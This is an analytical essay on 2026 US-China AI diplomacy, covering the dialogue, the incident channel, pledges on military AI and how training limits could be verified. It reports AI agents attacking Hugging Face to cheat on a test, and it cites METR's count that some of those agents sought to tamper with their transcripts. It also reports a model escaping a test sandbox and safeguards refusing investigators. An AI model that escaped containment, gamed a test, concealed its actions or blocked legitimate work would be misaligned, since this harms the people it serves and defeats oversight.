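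On 18 July, between Hugging Face's announcement and OpenAI's, protesters in 42 states held 142 demonstrations against data centres. The conservative group Humans First coordinated them. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York ordered a one-year halt to large new data centres, and the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat who had both welcomed the industry, also moved to pause or restrict them.

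This gave Coxon an audience that was ready to believe the worst of AI companies, which Hinton hadn't had in 2023. It explains the gap between Coxon and Sharma less well, because Sharma resigned just as opinion was turning. Between the two resignations, Anthropic also withheld Mythos, *The AI Doc* came out, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, and more than a thousand insiders signed a letter. Any of these could have made people more receptive to Coxon, and there is no way to isolate the effect of each.

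This kind of anger may slow AI development, but it does little for international coordination. Someone who objects to her electricity bill can get what she wants from her governor without China's cooperation. If enough states block construction, China's leaders may even get an American slowdown without conceding anything in return. Roussel and colleagues' model includes the danger that the country that is behind will treat the leading country's pause as a chance to catch up.

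### Talks that were already planned

According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, Reuters reported before Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May that his advisers wanted to use the trip to open a dialogue on AI and create a formal communication mechanism to avoid accidental conflicts. During the visit, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would hold talks.

The two governments described the agreement differently. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, who said the two countries should promote AI development and "improve the governance" of AI. He didn't say what the talks would cover. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said they would aim at "halting proliferation of powerful AI models" to non-state actors, such as terrorists and criminals. Trump spoke of "guard rails", according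 to The Next Web's *US and China reportedly plan a fresh round of AI talks*.

Specialists didn't expect much. One contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* called the summit "almost unfruitful" on science and technology. Chinese experts were a little more hopeful. The newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* quotes Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, who thought a "sweeping cooperation framework" was unrealistic and recommended narrower steps, including a way to communicate about AI incidents. She worried that one country might mistake a malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack by the other. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University also wanted incident reporting, but on equal terms rather than under rules that Washington alone had written. Both wrote two months before the attack on Hugging Face became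 public.

Bessent expected the talks to start within four to eight weeks, which meant by mid-July at the latest. On 14 July, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) was still discussing what the two sides should talk about. On 21 July, *US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say* (Chen, 2026) cited five people who expected the meeting in September, before Xi's visit to Washington. The report appeared on the same day as OpenAI's disclosure and about seven weeks before Coxon's post.

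So neither event can have started the talks. The July incidents did not obviously speed them up either, since the talks were already late and took place in the month Chen's sources had given.

### What the two governments announced

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet on the results, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese side's list.

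| | White House | Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| The talks | "established the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "agree on the establishment of the China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Their subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

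The texts match closely except in what they call the technology, so officials had evidently negotiated the wording. Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes the intelligence sound fake, and the White House said both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead. The Chinese list uses "AI" throughout. The discrepancy is minor, but it means China's official text doesn't reflect an agreement that the White House announced.

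China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, then went a little further than either document. PTI's *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026) reports him saying that the leaders had agreed to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI". The American side worked to narrow the result. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The United States had also asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern AI.

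The leaders sounded just as far apart. Xi said at the White House that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". Trump had posted earlier that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) takes as a sign that he still opposed guardrails. According to the newspaper, this was the first time the two men had jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity. That may be the best evidence that the summer's events got their attention, though it concerns what they discussed rather than any concessions they made.

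The channel resembles the 1963 hotline, but Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it wasn't clear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. The attack on Hugging Face might not have qualified. The channel also depends on companies detecting incidents and reporting them to their own government. Washington couldn't have warned Beijing about the attack during the days before OpenAI noticed it, and Anthropic took about three months to find its first case.

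In October the White House also reached an accord with six companies. This was domestic policy and committed nobody in China, but it could eventually help with coordination if Beijing could verify that the companies were complying.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at the annual summit of Pacific economies. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes them holding hands and hugging briefly, but says their disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved. Euronews reported that day, in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), that Trump rejected global AI rules while Xi wanted the two countries to cooperate on safety.

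The next day Bessent told CNBC the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Such an agreement would be broader than the 2024 statement by Joe Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither government had explained how it would work. Bessent's account also comes from the American side, and it deserves some caution after what happened with "super intelligence".

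On the scale that runs from talks to binding agreements, the year's results look like this:

| Result | Grade | Announced | Earlier signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government dialogue on AI | Talks | May, then September | American officials wanted it before the May visit |
| AI incident channel | Channel, with no definition of an incident | September | American officials wanted a communication mechanism before the May visit |
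| Humans in military decisions | Pledge, on the American account | November | The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons |
| Limits on developing AI | None | – | – |

In May 2024, American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva, and by November Biden and Xi had affirmed human control over nuclear weapons. In May 2026, the two countries' leaders agreed to hold talks, and by November they had apparently affirmed human control over military decisions. The results and pace were rather similar, even though 2024 had no escaped models and no post with 100 million views. The main addition in 2026 was the incident channel. Two years are far too few to settle anything, and Trump is a very different president from Biden, but the comparison weakens the case that the warnings of 2026 led to the diplomacy.

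The timing doesn't rule out that the warnings mattered. The talks had already slipped by two months and might have slipped further without them. In the weekend before the summit, Bessent focused on the channel, and the United States proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threatened national security. After a summer of reading about runaway models, officials may have pushed harder for that system than they would have in May. No official seems to have said so publicly, and any minutes are secret.

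### Mythos, trade and votes

Claude Mythos, the model Anthropic withheld in April because of its hacking skills, is more likely than the July incidents to have prompted US-China talks on AI, because it came before the Beijing summit. In May the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, gave the abilities of Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as a reason for Trump and Xi to discuss AI, and noted that Treasury Secretary Bessent had warned of large-scale AI attacks on American banks. That concern would give him a reason to want talks about keeping such models away from criminals.

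The model also drew attention in China, where a leading foreign policy institute cited it on 13 May as an example of how fast the risks were growing. Analysts told Reuters in July that Beijing's priorities for the talks included the model and how Washington would control the release of later ones. If any demonstration influenced this diplomacy, it was probably this one, and each government could see that the other had noticed it.

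But Mythos was a demonstration of capability, not of failure. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, learning how capable a rival is can make a race more dangerous, and there were signs of that too. Chen reports that Chinese authorities were considering limits on foreign access to their own best models, partly because of concern about what Mythos could do. Washington was considering restrictions on Chinese models at the same time. Both governments seem to have feared that hackers and terrorists would get hold of powerful AI. That shared fear is a good reason to talk, but a government can act on it without slowing its own AI development.

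Trade explains much of the rest. Trump and Xi met four times between October 2025 and November 2026, and leaders usually want agreements to announce when they meet. China's list of eight results from September puts AI seventh, after a tariff reduction covering $30 billion of goods and just before two giant pandas for Zoo Atlanta. Bessent, who led the AI talks for the United States, was also negotiating on trade. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication, which suggests that both governments wanted fewer unpleasant surprises in general.

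The thaw didn't extend to what decides who leads in AI. Stan (2026) reports in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that nothing had been signed after the May discussion and the AI chips Washington had licensed for sale to China still weren't shipping. By November, CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) was listing new American curbs on AI chips among the threats to the relationship.

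Domestic politics may explain why the United States wanted a dialogue but nothing stronger. Congressional elections were due in November 2026, most Americans thought AI was moving too fast, and Trump had based his policy on beating China. Talks and a hotline let him look responsible without slowing any American company. This is a guess about motives, but it fits what he agreed to and what Kratsios ruled out.

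Before the September summit, Asia Times reported that Chinese state media and other commentators said the Trump administration wanted to discuss AI because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. They pointed to the AI partnerships Beijing had just formed with 28 countries, and expected tighter American controls to follow. If officials in Beijing agreed, they saw that the Americans were afraid but thought the fear was of China rather than of AI.

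## Where the nuclear comparison breaks down for AI

When Reagan and Gorbachev declared in 1985 that nobody could win a nuclear war, neither had to explain what a nuclear war was. Trump and Xi have no equally clear statement to make about AI. Their officials used different names for the technology in 2026, and they disagree much more about what could go wrong with it than about what to call it.

### Too many dangers to film

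On a Center for Humane Technology podcast, Daniel Kwan conceded that nuclear war has one obvious worst case to film, while AI has many. His team's solution was to build *The AI Doc* around one story, about two directors waiting for their first children to be born. On the same podcast, Tristan Harris listed some things people think of when they worry about AI: a data centre on old farmland, a niece who can't find a job, and a model that rewrites its own code. A planning board could deal with the first and a jobs programme might help with the second, but only the third obviously calls for an agreement with China.

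People don't have to share a fear to support the same measure, though. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft AI treaty, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a halt mainly because they expect superintelligence to escape human control. They point out that a halt would also reduce mass unemployment and misuse, so people who don't believe in runaway AI might still support it. Reagan and Gorbachev also had partly different reasons for signing their treaty. But this works only if the different fears lead to the same remedy. A treasury secretary worried about hackers may see no need for a halt once the banks are secure.

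### Working out what happened

An atomic explosion leaves little doubt about what happened, but the facts of an AI failure can take weeks to become public. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face around the weekend of 11 July, and OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face who was responsible, according to Tom's Hardware. On 24 July, Fortune (2026) reported that neither company had given the exact date of the attack, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions about it. OpenAI and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published full accounts on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack.

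Investigators of an AI failure may have to check whether the AI altered its own records, a problem that doesn't arise with a nuclear reactor. According to ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and politics, OpenAI had launched about 1,200 agents, meaning AI models that carry out tasks by themselves, and some left notes for each other. By METR's count, at least a fifth were interested in tampering with their own transcripts to hide what they had done.

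People can also accept the facts and still disagree about whose fault it was. The security specialist Jake Williams called the July attack a control failure, because a properly contained model couldn't have done what these models did. Johannes Klingebiel, a researcher quoted in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, thought talk of AI "going rogue" let the company blame its model instead of its experiment. This disagreement matters for diplomacy because someone who blames careless staff will want better laboratories rather than limits on AI.

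The same ambiguity protects Chinese companies. In August an American firm, Frontier Security, announced that the Chinese model Kimi K3 had escaped a British test environment (Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chinese Startup Moonshot’s AI Model Breaks Out of Testing Environment, Researchers Say*). A summary on the OECD's incident monitor, *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026), says the model exploited a configuration flaw. Its developer, Moonshot, could therefore blame the British set-up, much as Anthropic blamed its own set-up.

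Nuclear events were sometimes hard to identify too, as scientists meeting in Geneva in 1958 found with underground tests. AI investigators from both countries could meet in the same way, and the August reports were a decent start. Their publishers also released them in Chinese, and three days later a newspaper run by China's science ministry covered them prominently and fairly neutrally. Six weeks is quick enough for treaty negotiators but much too slow in a crisis. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, warns that a government with little time to investigate might retaliate for what was only a malfunction.

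### Separate audiences

ABC's viewers watched the same pictures at the same hour, but people now get much of their news from feeds that differ from user to user, and they have more reason to doubt what they see there. Zhou Hongyi, who co-founded the Chinese security company Qihoo 360, complained after the July attack that anyone could now use AI to produce a professional-looking technical analysis full of jargon, whether or not it was right. People can therefore use AI to fake evidence about AI failures.

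Visible view counts, like the one under Jacob Coxon's resignation post, partly make up for this. Hashtags on Weibo, a Chinese site similar to X, serve some of the same purpose, and state-run channels promoted one saying that OpenAI had lost control of its model. A user who sees a hashtag everywhere can reasonably assume that others have seen it too, even though bots can inflate the numbers.

These signals work within each country but much less well between countries. The nuclear case had the same limit. Soviet television didn't buy *The Day After* until more than three years after the American broadcast, so American and Soviet viewers never formed a joint audience. AI's disadvantage is therefore smaller than the popular story of the film suggests.

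### What each country hears about the other

Chinese state media gave this American AI failure plenty of attention, though censors might be expected to hide such failures. On 24 July the state broadcaster CCTV reported in *OpenAI承认其模型失控* (2026) ("OpenAI admits its models lost control") that OpenAI's models had gone out of control. CCTV's expert, the digital economist Liu Xingliang, saw the attack as a natural result of models becoming more capable. He said the solution was to teach AI which lines it must never cross, rather than to make it stupid, and called for international cooperation. Two days later the Xinhua reporter Sun Jing wrote in *从一次“救场”看AI安全治理之道* (2026) ("Lessons for AI safety from a rescue") that the whole AI world had to take the warning seriously and that no country could stay safe alone.

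The rescue in that title refers to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Hugging Face used it to analyse the attack after American commercial models refused because their safeguards mistook the investigators for attackers. ChinaTalk concludes that Hugging Face mostly used GLM-5.2 to investigate afterwards, though many headlines credited the model with defending the company. A Chinese reader could easily have concluded that American AI was dangerous and that Chinese AI offered protection from it.

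Chinese state media were more hostile to the American warnings than to the news of the failure. On 30 August Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary channel under CCTV, described Anthropic as a tool of Washington's arms race and asked for a definition of safety that both countries could accept. When Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) said the real motive was market dominance. In the terms of the first section, news of the failure reached China largely without belief in the people interpreting it.

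Chinese AI failures get less attention at home. A New York Times article, excerpted in the blog post *The Chinese are optimistic about AI, no Doomers* (2026), reported that censors removed posts about self-driving car crashes after the crashes had attracted wide attention online. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the large platforms now use AI to find such material because people post far more than human censors can read. But the press did report on a Xiaomi car that crashed with its driver-assistance system engaged in March 2025, killing three people, and within weeks the government had restricted how carmakers could advertise and update such systems (Caixin Global (2025)). Still, a fatal crash on a public road is much harder to hide than a model that escapes from a company's servers.

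Western audiences can learn about Chinese models more easily because anyone can download many of the best ones. Frontier Security and the US standards agency, NIST (2026), didn't need Beijing's permission to test Kimi K3. NIST found that the model could break into small, weakly defended computer networks. Chinese researchers can't examine the leading American models in the same way. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, said of the American developers that "maybe only they themselves know where they are". So Chinese officials have to rely more on what American companies say, which Chinese state media tell them not to trust.

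Surveys seem to show that the Chinese public is hard to frighten about AI. In Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, cited by Asterisk magazine, more than 85% of Chinese respondents and fewer than 45% of Americans thought AI did more good than harm. In a 2024 survey published by the Jamestown Foundation, students at elite Chinese universities ranked AI lowest among threats to humanity's existence. But about 61% of them thought AI wouldn't be developed safely unless China and the United States cooperated.

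The Asterisk essay argues that some of the enthusiasm is really fear. Tens of millions of Chinese workers lost state jobs in the 1990s, and many people concluded that anyone who missed the next big change would be left behind for good. Someone with that history may call AI beneficial because she is afraid to ignore it. A frightening demonstration could make her more cautious, or convince her that AI is even more important than she thought.

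### Who has to know

Perhaps the public's view doesn't matter much, because a handful of people could make an agreement. Chinese leaders already know the idea that AI might escape control, so they don't need a film to introduce it. Chinese regulators first described that possibility in an official framework in 2024 and expanded on it a year later (AsiaOne, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, 2026). In July 2026, Xi spoke of refining measures "to forestall loss of control" (MIRI, *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, 2026).

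American officials can know this too. China published the latest version of its framework in both Chinese and English, evidently for foreign readers. Singer (2026) recalls in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the Americans sent technical experts to the 2024 Geneva talks to discuss extreme risks, while China sent diplomats who wanted to discuss export controls. He thinks both sides now take those risks seriously. A Shanghai laboratory has since run its own tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic's Jack Clark called the results similar to his company's.

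The American and Chinese governments may be fairly close to common knowledge that AI *could* escape human control. They don't have common knowledge of how likely the other thinks this is, or what the other would give up to prevent it. On 13 September China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced American models could seriously threaten China's critical infrastructure. An American reading this would learn that the minister was afraid of American AI, which is a reason for China to build its own.

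A few leaders are probably enough for talks or a hotline. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a conversation about seven years of unofficial American and Chinese meetings on AI and national security, attributes the meetings' survival to mutual interest rather than trust. The meetings never needed a mass audience. A long halt would need more people. An American president needs two-thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty, and a Chinese leader would have to explain a slowdown to citizens who learned in school that countries that fall behind get beaten.

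A halt would also need the cooperation of the people who build AI. In September, Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote in a widely shared post that other companies' models would develop even if he slowed down, so he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". He broke off a remark about communism because he worried about the censors, and said he didn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI with the most advanced AI (Zhang, 2026, *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*). In July, more than a thousand employees of American companies had signed a letter describing almost the same problem. Common knowledge between AI developers in the two countries might matter more than a film that a hundred million people watched.

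### Danger as an advertisement

A demonstration that a model is dangerous also shows that it is powerful. Five days after Amodei's call for a slowdown, Huawei's Xu told reporters that Chinese developers might be too far behind to notice the risks that worried the Americans. He said they "may need to speed up their pace" until they "could also feel the risks" (Reuters' *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet to see frontier* (2026)). Xu also wanted to balance development and safety, and Huawei stands to gain from faster development because it sells the computing equipment required. But some Chinese commentators agreed with him that China should speed up, and thought catching up first and managing risks later suited the country better, according to the technology site Kuai Keji's *美国巨头们呼吁放缓AI开发* (2026) ("American giants call for slower AI development").

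Americans drew similar conclusions. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, said that the safeguards on American models had hindered Hugging Face's defenders, and that there was no reason to limit those models on tasks Chinese models would do (Fortune (2026)). In September, Trump answered calls for a slowdown by saying he wanted to keep America's lead over China. Chen (2026) reported this to Chinese readers in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*.

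Rivals wanted the atomic bomb too, and Stalin ordered a crash programme to build one the same month the United States bombed Hiroshima. AI is more tempting because governments can use it every day, in offices and hospitals as well as in war, whereas they mostly hope never to use nuclear weapons.

Campaigners could try to avoid this by showing AI disobeying its owner instead of defeating someone else's defences. Few governments would buy a missile that sometimes flew back to its launch site. The July attack came close to showing this, because OpenAI's models broke into another American company to cheat on a test. But the attack also showed AI defeating someone else's defences, and Liu Xingliang and Sacks each found a reason to keep improving AI. Xu's remark is slightly more hopeful than it first appears, because he seems to expect Chinese developers to share the Americans' worries once they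 have similar models. If he is right, the two countries might agree about the danger only after both have built such models.

### Private owners

In 1987 two governments owned all the missiles their treaty covered. The technology expert R. David Edelman points out in the Brookings conversation that AI came mainly from private companies, with help from universities, and that no state has a monopoly on it. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence count of nearly 1,000 large language models in China alone.

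This affects the demonstration as well as any agreement that follows. The companies often learn of a failure first, and they have to consider investors and lawyers before they tell anyone. Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap", in which companies and universities have the best knowledge of AI risks but governments have the power to act on it. The new incident channel also requires the other side to answer. Thorbecke recalls that China declined a call from the Pentagon during the 2023 spy-balloon crisis. She would rather see companies and researchers exchange safety information directly.

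Governments can still restrict AI that private companies own. In June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to block distribution of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models after receiving reports that someone had bypassed Fable's safeguards on hacking. Private companies also made the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and DuPont's change of position helped the negotiators. A company has less reason than a government to care about national prestige, so it may be easier to buy off. But it can't promise that its competitors will stop, and nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

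### What inspectors would have to check

An inspector at a missile base in 1988 could count the missiles and watch soldiers destroy them. AI's nearest equivalent is the specialised chip. These chips are expensive, and developers of the most advanced models need thousands of them. But a missile has one purpose, whereas a data centre might use the same chips to run chatbots one week and train a forbidden model the next.

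Scher and colleagues propose limiting AI training by the number of arithmetic operations used to produce a model. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. The upper limit is strict, since DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about four times that many operations. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. People could keep using existing models.

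The proposal includes no ratings of its measures, so the last column below is a rough judgement based on what Scher and colleagues write about the technology.

| What to check | Method | Possible now? |
|---|---|---|
| Newly made chips | Follow them from the factory | Largely, because few companies can make them |
| Chips already sold | Sales records, electricity use, spying, surprise inspections | Probably for big data centres, less so for small stores |
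| What the chips are doing | Inspectors on site, later tamper-resistant devices inside chips | Only with continuing physical access |
| Methods used in approved training | Inspectors compare them with a permitted list | Only if developers open their work to inspectors |
| Forbidden research | Interviews, whistleblowers, spying | Partly |

Countries would have to find the chips already sold, because each side would assume that the other was hiding some. Remote checks would be less intrusive but are still at an early stage, so foreign inspectors would have to enter the data centres that hold a country's commercial and perhaps military secrets. Scher and colleagues admit that inspections could leak sensitive information.

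The ban on research is the hardest part of the proposal to accept, but without it, limits on computing would become harder to enforce as training methods improve. Sixteen H100s running at half speed would need about four years to perform 10²⁴ operations, enough to train a model the proposal forbids. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability threefold each year. After four years of such progress, the same chips could train an equally capable model in about 18 days. Inspectors would then have to monitor ever smaller collections of chips, and eventually home computers. The proposal therefore restricts the research itself, which perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do. Monitoring that many people is feasible, but they could hide their ideas much more easily than a country can hide missiles.

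Governments could begin with what is easiest to verify, as they did with the 1963 test ban. For AI, that would be new chips and very large data centres. Scher and colleagues suggest building up to the full agreement in stages. But developers might move their work to whatever the first stage left out, as the superpowers moved their nuclear tests underground.

### Four years

The missiles changed so little between the broadcast of *The Day After* and the treaty that terms Reagan had offered in 1981 still made sense in 1987. AI negotiators can't count on the technology staying that stable. At the rate Scher and colleagues cite, the computing needed for a given ability would fall 81-fold in four years. A single invention can also bring a sudden jump. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of ordinary progress by another estimate they cite. Capabilities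 also spread quickly. Anthropic withheld Mythos in April 2026, and by late July NIST had found that Kimi K3 could take over a simulated company network in one attempt out of ten, though the best American models were still far more reliable.

The four years are a poor guide to how long an AI agreement would take, though, because most of the delay had to do with who led the Soviet Union. Governments that already had a text or proposal settled the test ban in ten days of talks and the Chernobyl conventions in five months. AI negotiators might move as fast if they had a draft that both sides had already studied, although letting foreign inspectors into data centres would be a far bigger concession than anything in those agreements.

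Speed also affects what an agreement would have to cover. Scher and colleagues want governments to stop before anyone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe, because limits on training would then be enough. Once such a model exists, inspectors also have to control who runs it. That requires more intrusive checks, and running a model takes fewer chips than training it. A failure frightening enough to persuade both governments might well come from such a model, and if its developer had released the weights, copies could be on computers all over the world before negotiations began.
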